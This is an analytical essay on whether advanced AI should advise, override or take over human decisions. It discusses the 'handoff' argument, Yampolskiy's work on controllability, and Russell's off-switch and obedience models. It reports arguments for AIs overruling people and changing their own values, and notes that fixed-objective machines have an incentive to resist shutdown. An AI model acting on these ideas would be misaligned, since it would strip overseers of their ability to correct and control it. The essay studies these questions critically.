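# Must powerful AI advice override human preferences, and what would make it legitimate?

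## What is being asked: advice, orders, preferences and legitimacy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already take part in human decisions. A satnav picks a driver's route, and some American judges see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. The driver and the judge can both ignore the output. Writers on AI governance and political philosophy disagree about whether people should keep that freedom once AI systems have better judgment than they do about facts, and perhaps about morals. Some would transfer high-stakes decisions to AI systems, a step they call handoff. Others think a machine can be useful by serving people's existing preferences, or that it may advise but never command, or that it may bind people under strict conditions.

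The disagreement is partly about values and partly about words. "Override", "preference", "advice" and "legitimate" each have several meanings, and people can easily prove a point about one meaning and then claim it for another.

### The dilemma

This report uses an invented example throughout. A town of 10,000 people stands on a flood plain. An AI system with an excellent record of forecasting floods advises the town to move to higher ground, but 6,500 residents want to stay.

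The advice changes nothing if everyone was about to move anyway. In the example, most people were not, so the advice does good only if people leave when they want to stay. The adviser therefore seems useful only to the extent that people act against their inclination. The wider the gap between the machine's judgement and theirs, the more often the two will disagree, and the more tempting it becomes to let the machine do more than advise.

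Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people make the changes they mind least, so the moral errors left for an AI to correct will tend to be the ones people least want to give up. He therefore expects the most radical recommendations to conflict most with human preferences. His main example is wild animal suffering. If a superintelligent adviser called for drastic action on it, he thinks people would probably ignore the advice, much as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it.

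This forecast rests on an analogy, and it conflates two ways advice can fail. People may not believe the advice, or they may believe it and not care. The selection argument is also incomplete. Some errors survive because people are attached to them, but others, such as drinking from lead pipes, survive because nobody has noticed them. Bentham's Bulldog partly concedes this when he says that most people have never thought about wild animal suffering.

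The first half of the dilemma also overlooks the many people who have no inclination before they ask. A resident who is torn between staying and going can follow the advice without acting against a preference.

### Three things "override" can mean

We need to clarify what "preference" means before we can say whether a machine has overridden one. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad remark that "human preferences" is a flexible expression and that writers on AI often leave its meaning to intuition.

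A driver wants to be home by six and plans to take the motorway. Her satnav sends her through several villages instead, because a lorry has overturned ten miles ahead. The route looks absurd to her, but she takes it and gets home at ten to six. In the terms of the dilemma, she acted against her inclination, but she gave up nothing she cared about. She wanted the motorway only because she believed it was faster, so once she stopped believing that, she had no reason to want it.

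A doctor's advice often works the same way. A man with chest pain thinks he has indigestion and wants to go to bed. The doctor tells him it is his heart, and he goes to hospital. The advice went against his wish to go to bed but served his wish to stay alive, and the more it surprised him, the more he gained by hearing it.

So there are three different events that people describe as an override:

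- Someone overrules a choice when they bring about something other than what a person has decided. A satnav that locked the steering wheel and drove through the villages itself would do this, even if it was right about the lorry.
- Someone corrects a preference about means when they show a person that the thing she wants will not get her what she wants it for. If she then changes her own mind, nobody has overruled her.
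- Someone defeats a final preference when they bring about an outcome that goes against what a person wants for its own sake. If the driver loves the motorway at dusk and doesn't mind being late, a car that takes her home through the villages defeats a final preference.

The first of these can happen with or without the last, a difference philosophers have long used in writing about paternalism (interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry distinguishes a weak paternalist, who would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, from a strong one, who would also interfere with mistaken ends. Forcing a seat belt on someone who prefers safety to convenience is weak paternalism. Forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in his hair is strong paternalism. Both people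 lose a choice, but only the motorcyclist loses something he wanted for its own sake. In another of the entry's examples, a man jumps from a window. A weak paternalist may stop him if he thinks he will float down, but only a strong paternalist may stop him if he jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important.

This distinction gives two versions of the town example. In the first, the residents misjudge the risk. Suppose they believe a ruinous flood has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, when the true figure is 1 in 50. They would put the chance of at least one such flood over thirty years at about 6% (1 − 0.998³⁰), when it is really about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). They want a safe place to bring up children, and they think they have one. In the second version, the residents know the 45% figure but would rather take the chance than live anywhere else, because their family graves, the river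 and neighbours they have known for fifty years are there.

Advice to move gives the mistaken residents a fact they need, and if they believe it and go, it overrides nothing. The attached residents learn nothing new from the same advice. Moving them would defeat a final preference, and the AI's skill at forecasting floods is irrelevant to whether that preference is bad. To justify calling it bad, the AI would need to be right about what makes a life go well, which is a different question and much harder to check than a flood forecast.

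This considerably weakens the dilemma. The phrase "against their inclination" applies to the driver, the man with chest pain and the mistaken residents, but none of them has to give up an end to benefit. The dilemma remains when people have the facts and the recommendation still goes against what they finally want, or when they are wrong about the facts and don't believe the adviser. If 6,500 mistaken residents don't believe the forecast, overruling their choice might serve their final preference for safety, but whether anyone may do so is still an open question.

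Real preferences are also more mixed than those in the two versions of the town. The same woman may want her house partly because she thinks it is safe and partly because her mother died in it, and she may not know how much each reason matters to her until someone tells her the house isn't safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), who defends steering people's choices in their own interest, would test such steering by whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". He concedes that some cases are especially difficult, and suggests that designers then examine people's welfare directly or look at what informed people actively choose. This introduces informed preferences, which are what someone would want if they knew the facts and had reasoned well about them. They may differ from anything the person wants today.

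Some people also want to decide for themselves, for its own sake. The encyclopedia entry quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". If the mistaken residents feel this way about their town, forcing them uphill serves one of their final preferences but defeats another, whereas telling them about the flood defeats neither.

### Advising, persuading, commanding, and acting without asking

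How a machine uses its judgement matters as much as whether the judgement is right. Thomas Hobbes complained in *Leviathan* (1651) that people confuse counsel with command because both can be phrased as imperatives such as "do this". He wrote that someone who commands expects no reason other than his own will, while someone who counsels draws his reasons from the benefit to the listener. Hobbes inferred from this that nobody is obliged to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it.

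His further claim that commands serve the commander's own benefit is hard to accept, because a mayor who orders an evacuation may gain nothing by it. His distinction based on where the reasons come from is more convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) entry draws a similar line between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something, while a practical authority gives them a reason to act simply by telling them to. When a legitimate government sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to obey it, even if 60 would have been just as safe.

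Hobbes adds a twist that matters a great deal for AI. If a man promises to follow counsel, he says, the counsel turns into the nature of a command. Imagine that the town council passes a bylaw to carry out whatever the flood system recommends. The system produces the same sentence as before, but the sentence has become a binding recommendation, one that takes effect whether or not the people it concerns agree. Nobody could tell the difference by looking at the software. (Between free advice and a binding order there are many degrees, such as a duty to give reasons for refusing.)

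It also matters who receives the advice. Households can refuse advice that the AI gives them directly. If the AI advises the council instead, the council can refuse, but once it agrees and issues an order, the 6,500 can't, so it makes little difference to them that the AI was only advising.

Persuasion is harder to classify. Hobbes called it exhortation, "counsel vehemently pressed", and distrusted it because the exhorter plays on common passions with metaphors and examples instead of reasoning strictly. He thought it suited crowds, since a single listener can interrupt and examine the argument. An AI system could hold separate conversations with 10,000 residents. This would let each resident interrupt and examine the argument, but the system could also tailor its appeal to each resident's fears.

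Much modern steering works without giving people reasons. A nudge, as Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define it, changes how options appear so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Sunstein's list of nudges includes both a GPS and subliminal messages urging people to eat healthy food. That category is too broad for this report, because a driver can ask why the GPS recommends a turn and judge whether the reason is good enough, but she can't assess a subliminal message she doesn't notice.

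The same problem comes up with AI. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, argues that AI "choice engines" could make up for people's missing information and biases while preserving their autonomy. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that even a choice engine with an opt-out steers people toward choices they would not have made on their own. That is true, but the satnav and the heart doctor do this too, so it can't be the whole objection. The better objection is to steering that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it.

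Finally, a system may act without asking anyone. An AI that controlled the flood gates or the town's repair budget could make the low streets unliveable within a few years without issuing any recommendation. The residents would have nothing to refuse, and they might not even learn that anyone had made a decision.

### Legitimacy, and what it is not

Suppose the AI is right about the flood and the council orders everyone to move. The order may save lives, but that doesn't settle whether the council, or the AI behind it, had the legitimacy to decide. Legitimacy is the moral right of a person, body or system to make a decision for others.

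Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply the idea to automated decision systems, software that wholly or partly automates decisions about people, from university admissions to pretrial detention. They define power as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests, and they ask what could make such power morally permissible among free and equal people. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate the question of who may decide from the questions of how power is used and what it is used for. For example, Magistrate Smith may set my bail conditions and Joe may not, and the reason can't be that Joe would do it badly, because he might do it very well.

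They give the example of a friend who spends on impulse and is drawn to high-risk investments. You invest brilliantly, care about your friend and would manage the money scrupulously. You would make better decisions, but you still have no right to take over the account. On this view, accuracy, efficiency and fairness describe how well someone uses power, but don't show that they have a right to it. A stranger from the next valley could run a perfectly fair lottery to decide which streets moved first, but he would have no right to run it.

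The example concerns one adult's private affairs, where leaving the friend alone is always an option. A flood plain is different because someone has to decide whether to fund the levee, and that decision is made for everyone, including the 3,500 who have not asked to stay. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge but reject some theorists' view that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would do better. The definition of legitimacy doesn't settle the matter, since it covers what the right is but not how anyone might earn it.

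Power without legitimacy can still be used permissibly. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime had no right to rule but had good reason to enforce its law against murder. Similarly, a passer-by may drag a resident out of a house that is already flooding, but this doesn't give him a say in where she lives next year.

Advice raises the question of legitimacy even when someone can decline it. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in courts, informs a decision that the judge makes. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that its maker, Northpointe, nonetheless gained influence that the state used to hold over pretrial detention, and that this new relation between a firm and a defendant needs its own justification.

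Legitimacy is also distinct from practical authority, since on some views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) entry surveys, a state may be permitted to issue commands that its citizens have no duty to obey. (Joseph Raz's theory of authority, by contrast, ties the two together.)

Legitimacy is easily confused with acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber used the word to mean the belief of the governed that their rulers rule rightly, and a lot of social science has followed him. Surveys and experiments measure this perceived legitimacy, which matters because people won't support or use a system they think has no right to decide, and because public disapproval can force an institution to change. But people can be wrong about legitimacy, as they were about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct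 came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think the risk of error is particularly high with automated systems, which look objective, often run on secret code, and go unquestioned once people use them every day. Both researchers would treat public opinion as a rough guide at best.

Suppose a poll in the flood-plain town finds that 9,000 of the 10,000 people are content to let the AI decide, mostly because they think a machine has nothing to gain. A year later, a reporter discovers that a property developer paid to have the AI adjusted. The 9,000 really had accepted a decision that the developer had no right to make.

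## The case that humans should hand the decision to the machine

Bentham's Bulldog makes two claims in a June 2026 essay, a personal guest post that does not state Forethought's position. A reader could accept either claim without the other. The first is that humanity should aim to eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, provided the right AIs take over. The second is that these AIs should reflect on moral arguments and revise their values when the arguments are good, instead of preserving a tidied-up version of what people value today.

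He thinks AIs could take over gradually, without a coup, because they do the work better. He sees a similar handoff when voters leave most decisions to the people they elect, and each generation leaves the world to the next without anyone deciding that it should. He also likes the idea of giving political rights to digital minds, meaning AI systems whose welfare matters morally. They could become so numerous that they would make nearly all the decisions.

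### Why good advice would not be enough

His case for the AIs rests on virtue, competence and speed. Evolution built humans without regard for morality, but developers can build AIs with moral aims, so he sees no comparable limit on how honourable or compassionate an AI could become. He thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Anthropic's Claude were coherent enough to be president (he says it isn't), he suspects he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He also expects hard problems that need intelligence more than goodness, such as stopping small groups from using future technology to threaten a whole civilisation. Some of these problems may develop too fast for any human to decide in time.

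A human government could get much of this by asking the AI and doing what it recommends. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that consultation will work best for a while, as it did in chess when a human and an engine together could beat a stronger engine. He thinks the human becomes a liability after that. If an amateur could veto Magnus Carlsen's moves, Carlsen would play worse, because he is usually right when they disagree.

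He expects people to veto moral advice in particular. Besides the meat-eaters who don't change their diet, he points out that people seldom take experts very seriously on questions that evidence can't settle, and that those who conclude they ought to give most of their money to charity rarely do.

Ignoring some of the advice wouldn't always lose most of the benefit. In the flood-plain town, if the AI persuades 3,000 of the 6,500 people to leave, those 3,000 are safe. But ignoring some advice could lose most of the benefit if, as Bentham's Bulldog thinks possible, nearly all the value of the long-run future depends on getting a few philosophical questions right. One of his examples comes from population ethics. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, so they can prefer an enormous population with barely tolerable lives to a smaller, happier one. Critical-level theorists count an extra life as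 an improvement only if its welfare passes some threshold. A totalist might think the critical-level theorist's ideal world achieves about 1% of the possible value, while a critical-level theorist might think the totalist's ideal world is actively bad.

He then compares three futures. In the best, people or AIs organise the world around the right values. In the second, they organise it around a compromise between reasonable values. In the third, which he expects if humans keep control, nobody directs the world and it continues much as it does now. He guesses that the second is worth less than 10% of the best, and the third less than 10% of the second. By these guesses, human control would achieve less than 1% of the value of the best future.

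These estimates are only guesses, and the argument depends heavily on them. Someone who thought that muddling along would achieve 60% of what is possible would have far less reason to risk that on an AI that might turn out badly.

### Six conditions, and a share for humans

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want anyone to hand over power to today's models. He sets six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. It could come from consistently good behaviour when they have the chance to misbehave, or from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings to find out what it is trying to do.
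- Philosophical aptitude: the AIs really want to find moral truths, sometimes reach moral views that people don't hold, and change their minds in response to evidence.
- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values, unless they have strong reason to think they have found the correct ones.
- Coherence: their preferences stay fairly stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are clever enough for the decisions people give them, and immensely cleverer than humans before they take over most decisions.
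- Testing: they have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have then spent a period advising humans on high-stakes decisions.

He also suggests a compromise in which humans would have full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while the AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care a lot about Earth and hardly at all about distant galaxies, so both sides could get most of what they want. He admits that this might fail, because most people might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be filling it with barely tolerable lives.

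The flood-plain town would fall within the human share, so under this compromise nobody would overrule the 6,500. But the Earth's wild animals would fall within it too, and their suffering is his main example of a wrong that people will refuse to put right. He accepts this in a footnote, where he says that good values almost everywhere else would be worth serious moral errors nearby. The compromise makes his proposal much less threatening than its title suggests, but it corrects none of the errors he uses to show that advice will fail on Earth.

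Under a handoff, most humans would lose their say over the largest decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that refusing to hand off could disenfranchise far more beings. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, but tells readers not to take the number too literally. Even if it is uncertain whether digital minds have welfare, he thinks a handoff could be expected to benefit billions of them for each human who loses a vote. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, disagreeing with those who hold that expertise confers no right to rule.

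A reader commenting at Forethought points out that if digital minds could vote, whoever controls the AIs could mass-produce voters. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs controlled by a corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he supports handoff only to virtuous ones. The reader replies that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait for everyone to hand them power, and then rewrite them, because it would still control them. This seems right, and none of the six conditions rules it out, since they all concern the AI itself rather than who can alter it. The essay separately suggests that governments could require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion, or could build the AIs through a joint international project. The reader doubts that these safeguards would hold, because a conspiracy would need only a few people.

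### Protected or respected

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also thinks that people can't both keep the final say and get everything a superintelligence could do for them, and he finds this alarming. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) describes what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym, because it has worked out that the passenger could do with some exercise.

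In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) writes, "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." The car that follows orders literally can get its passenger killed, and the passenger of the last car no longer decides where to go. He thinks the two options in between trade safety against control without guaranteeing either.

His argument for this depends on the claim that a superintelligent ideal adviser would by definition have values that are different from ours and better, because an adviser with the same values "would not be very useful". He concludes that it would have to force its values on people or replace them with others who already share its values. But a satnav can be useful to a driver without having better values than hers, because it has information about the road that she lacks.

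Yampolskiy also offers a paradox. If someone orders an obedient AI to disobey, it can't comply without violating the order. This shows that no machine can obey every conceivable order, but neither can a human employee, and nobody concludes that employees are uncontrollable. He sets out to prove that people can't have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", a very high standard that air travel doesn't meet either.

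The choice is also less stark if control has levels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes these levels and notes that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For example, a passenger can let the car choose the lane and still decide which city to go to.

Yampolskiy's worry remains serious even if the proof doesn't work, because nobody has shown that people can keep control of something much smarter than they are. He doesn't recommend giving up. He wants an "undo" button for any decision to put AI in charge, suggests relying on collections of narrower systems, and would consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the argument published in Daily Philosophy, he calls a balance between human control and AI autonomy "our best chance to protect our species". Bentham's Bulldog would hand over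 power once people have good evidence of alignment, but Yampolskiy doesn't think any such evidence could be good enough.

### Plato's rulers and Dahl's reply

The case for handing decisions to AI extends an old idea, that the wisest should rule. Plato wanted philosophers to govern because they understood what was good, although he partly abandoned the idea in his later work, the *Laws*, as Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) notes. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) identifies the premise that "the one who sees more governs better" behind Plato's philosopher-king, Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and pains, and socialist central planning.

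The political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of rule guardianship and spent years arguing against it. In an essay adapted from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, he says guardians must know what is morally good for the public, know how to bring it about, and have virtue, which he defines as the ability and will to pursue that good. These requirements closely match three of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions: philosophical aptitude, intelligence and alignment.

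Dahl's best-known objection to rule by guardians, as Rost (2026) summarises it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is that it demands knowledge and virtue that are practically impossible to attain, and that no identifiable group has ever shown the required competence. Defenders of handing decisions to a machine can accept all of this and reply that they aren't proposing rule by humans. Rost therefore asks whether Dahl's critique depends on the limitations of people or on something about government itself.

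Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, sets out two further arguments of Dahl's that do depend on government itself. The first is that an elite that knows the moral truth is not guaranteed to act on it unless the people control that elite. The second is that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects both. He thinks some people are inevitably better at governing than others, so he questions universal suffrage.

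If developers could build virtue into a machine, that would answer the first of these arguments. The second gets harder to answer, because the people would have to pick out a superior mind whose reasoning they may not be able to follow.

### Who would check the machine

Bentham's Bulldog thinks human moral judgement is poor, yet humans would have to judge whether an AI's is good. His sequel to the handoff essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, responds that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write, and that many people who could never match the philosopher Derek Parfit can tell that he was very good. Philosophers could therefore grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train AIs somewhat better than the philosophers, and those AIs would grade the next generation.

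He considers another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would then test them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics or forecasting, and ask the best performers about ethics. If very different methods led to the same moral answer, that would be some evidence for it.

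He gives about a 60% chance that humanity could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and he thinks they would likely at least get closer than humans do. He also describes ways the plans could fail. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally skilled and never agree. Reflection might make an AI's beliefs more consistent but leave it with false starting points, and the habits that lead to good forecasts might be useless in ethics. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubts that having AIs grade their successors would work well enough.

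The town shows how different the two kinds of checking are. If the AI says a river has a 1 in 50 chance of flooding each year, engineers can compare its forecasts with what happens on hundreds of rivers. Nobody can test in this way its judgement that staying near family graves and old neighbours isn't worth a 45% risk of ruin over thirty years. An excellent flood record would satisfy much of the testing condition without giving the residents any evidence that the AI understands why the graves matter to them.

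The grading plan also weakens part of the case for handing over the decision. If people can recognise moral reasoning better than their own, they can recognise good moral advice, so the risk that they won't believe it is a weak reason to take the decision away from them. If they can't, they also can't tell when the AI is ready to take over. A small panel of philosophers might recognise better reasoning even if the public can't, but the public would then have to trust the panel and whoever appointed it, which at the moment would probably be an AI company. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, argues that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern AI behaviour.

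A mistake would matter less if people could reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process something like a constitutional convention. But if people judge too badly to veto a single decision, as his chess example implies, it is hard to see why they should be trusted to know when to take back all of them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the same difficulty by asking who is qualified to resist a judgement that everyone deems superintelligent, and warns of "blind deference".

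He reasonably replies that leaving power with humans is risky too, since humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. He says it isn't obvious that starting with humans and perhaps moving to AI is safer than the reverse. But humans who keep power can still hand it over later if they change their minds, whereas once they have handed it over, they need the AIs' cooperation to get it back.

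### Would people really ignore the advice?

That leaves people who believe the advice but don't act on it. Bentham's Bulldog offers two analogies as evidence that this would happen, one to meat-eating and one to charitable giving. He says it would "probably" happen, and he is probably right about some recommendations.

Both analogies, however, concern private sacrifices. A person who gives up bacon loses the bacon without changing anything at the farm. Public decisions are different, because someone who would never give up meat alone may still vote for a farm animal law that binds everybody. Bentham's Bulldog himself says that human decision-making has improved dramatically over time. He objects that it may not improve enough before someone settles the future for good, which leaves open how much good advice could speed up the improvement. Researchers can test how people respond to advice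 they can refuse.

"Hand power to the AIs" is itself a piece of moral advice that most people don't want to hear, and people who would ignore an AI's advice about wild animals would probably ignore this too. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already accept leaving the future to later generations who will disagree with them, and that a chief executive may step down for a more capable successor who doesn't share all of his values.

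He could also say that people sometimes bind themselves in advance because they know they'll be weak later. A man who can't stop eating biscuits may give the tin to his flatmate. The Forethought podcast discusses whether humanity should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did before he sailed past the Sirens. People might sensibly agree to a process even though they would refuse some of its decisions. This is probably the best answer available, but Odysseus chose to be bound. If 3,500 residents vote to bind the whole town to the AI's decision, the other 6,500 haven't agreed to it.

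Bentham's Bulldog also expects selection pressure to push societies into handing decisions to AI, whether or not anyone is persuaded that they should. He may be right, but this is a poor reason to welcome the handoff. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the same process as a danger. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, it uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people delegate important decisions because of competition and strong trust in AI. A government that hands over power because its rivals are doing so is unlikely to wait until all six conditions are met. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even a gradual handoff would include identifiable decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, at which people could stop and check.

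### If there are no moral facts

The argument is strongest if some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. The AI could then discover that people are wrong about their deepest values, just as it could discover that they are wrong about the river.

If there are no such facts, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI act like a parliament of the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would end up as totalists, 30% would think morality concerns benefits to particular people, and 20% would be critical-level theorists. The AI would give the three views seats in those proportions. This role is much more modest, because the machine's authority would come from what people themselves would conclude if they thought long enough, rather than from a standard outside them.

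He thinks people should follow the AI in either case. If knowing more would make you refuse a drink (because it's poisoned, say), you have a reason not to drink it now. He argues that moral facts are similar, since they describe something like what your wiser self would care about.

The poison example is weaker than the argument requires. The warning helps the drinker stay alive, which he already wants, so it only corrects a preference about means. A resident who learns that her love of the river is objectively unimportant gets no help with anything she wants. She may care about the river without caring about "the good", whatever that turns out to be. Bentham's Bulldog replies that few people both believe in moral facts and don't mind ignoring them, and that a true moral claim by definition describes something you should care about. Even if he is right about the definition, that gives her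 a reason to change her mind, but it doesn't follow that anyone may move her before she does.

A commenter on the essay at Forethought asks how an AI that shares human values could conclude that human values are wrong. Bentham's Bulldog defines an aligned AI as one with the values its creators tried to give it, so an AI told to pursue whatever is truly good could disagree with its creators and still be aligned. But an AI might reach a surprising moral conclusion either because it had found a truth people had missed or because its training had gone wrong, and people couldn't tell which from the conclusion alone. He says that once people have some assurance of the AI's philosophical ability, they can ask it whether there are objective moral truths and what they are. That assurance would have to come from the grading and testing plans, which he admits have difficulties.

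Some writers who share his concern with getting ethics right see a route to a very good future other than handoff. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial agreement about morality, combined with trade, as the most likely route. People who care about distant galaxies could bargain with people who care about Earth, much as in his own division of the universe. They could use AI advice throughout and still make the deal themselves.

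## The case that a machine can be useful by serving the preferences people have

Yampolskiy argued that an adviser with the same values as the people it advises wouldn't be much use to them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants machines whose only aim is to get people what they want. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he estimates that raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion, and he thinks general-purpose AI could do it just by making better use of existing technology. People already want to be better off, so a machine could do this without changing anyone's values.

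Russell worries about how engineers build AI. In what he calls the standard model, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Elsewhere, people can hardly ever write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will pursue what they wrote even where they meant something else. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of social media algorithms that maximise clicks, which he says learn to make users more predictable instead of simply showing them what they like. A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever the objective is, because a robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off.

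He proposes three principles instead:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

A machine can serve people's preferences without copying their desires. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell describes a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't come to want coffee itself. Watching her changes the robot's information about her but not its aim.

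Researchers study the proposal with a model called an assistance game. A human and a machine receive the same payoff, which measures how well the outcome satisfies the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those preferences are. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because she knows it is watching, she can teach it. When making coffee, for example, she might take longer than necessary to show the machine where she keeps the spare beans, and the machine might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

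Conventional training, by contrast, rewards a system for outputs that people approve of and tends to neglect what happens afterwards, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) notes. Assistance games are harder to use because computers usually can't solve them exactly. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), AssistanceZero was the first method to work at scale, in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

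### Why an uncertain machine would leave its off switch alone

A machine that serves someone's preferences might still overrule her choices. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when it would gain by doing so. The machine is considering a single action whose value to her is U, which is negative if the action would harm her. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. She knows U, but the machine can only assign probabilities to its possible values.

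If the machine decides without the person, it can act, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It picks the better option and gets max(E[U], 0). If it waits and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting can't have the lower expected value. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the machine thinks the action might help and might also harm, waiting is strictly better.

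Suppose an AI assistant could book a resident's move from the flood plain to a house on the hill. It estimates an 80% chance that the move is worth +10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, since she may love the river more than she has said. Booking the move without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the assistant asks and she knows what she wants, she says yes in the good case and no in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking doubles the assistant's expected value even though it was already fairly sure of the answer.

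Waiting helps only because her reply carries information. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a standard theorem that the expected value of information is never negative.

Suppose the resident gives the wrong answer with probability p, whether the move is good or bad for her. She then accepts a good move with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so asking is worth 8(1 − p) − 4p, or 8 − 12p. This falls below 4, the value of booking the van without asking, once p is greater than one third. If she is wrong one time in ten, asking is worth 6.8 and the assistant should ask. If she is wrong half the time, asking is worth only 2 and the assistant does better by booking the van.

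A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, because people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the probability that the resident allows the action be 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β is 0 for a perfect judge and grows as her choices become more random. With β at 10, she would turn down the good move about 27% of the time but accept the bad one only about 12%, and asking her would still be worth about 5.4.

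They also work out the general case in which the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × (how steeply her chance of saying yes rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that she goes against the machine's best guess).

Waiting for a person's decision helps when the machine is unsure and her choices track what is good for her, but not when the machine is confident and her choices are erratic. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show him a big red off switch.

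A machine with no information about what people want can't propose anything worth approving, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. The more actions it has to choose from, the more value is lost to this extra uncertainty.

### When following orders serves people badly

The human in the off-switch game only approves or refuses. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the machine decides each time whether to obey.

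A machine that always obeys can never do better than her orders. If she tells it to take the motorway because she hasn't heard about the overturned lorry, it takes the motorway. To do better, it has to disobey her at least some of the time. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine which works out her preferences from all her past orders, and then does what is best by that estimate, does at least as well on average as an obedient one. The two do equally well only if she never gives a bad order. (The proof assumes that the machine has the right model of her.)

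The machine eventually gains most from disobeying a person who gives poor orders, but it takes longer to learn what that person wants because poor orders reveal less. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

So Russell's approach doesn't rule out overriding people. A machine could overrule a person's choice to serve their final preference, as a weak paternalist would. But in these models the machine has no reason to work against the final preference itself, because its payoff comes only from satisfying that preference.

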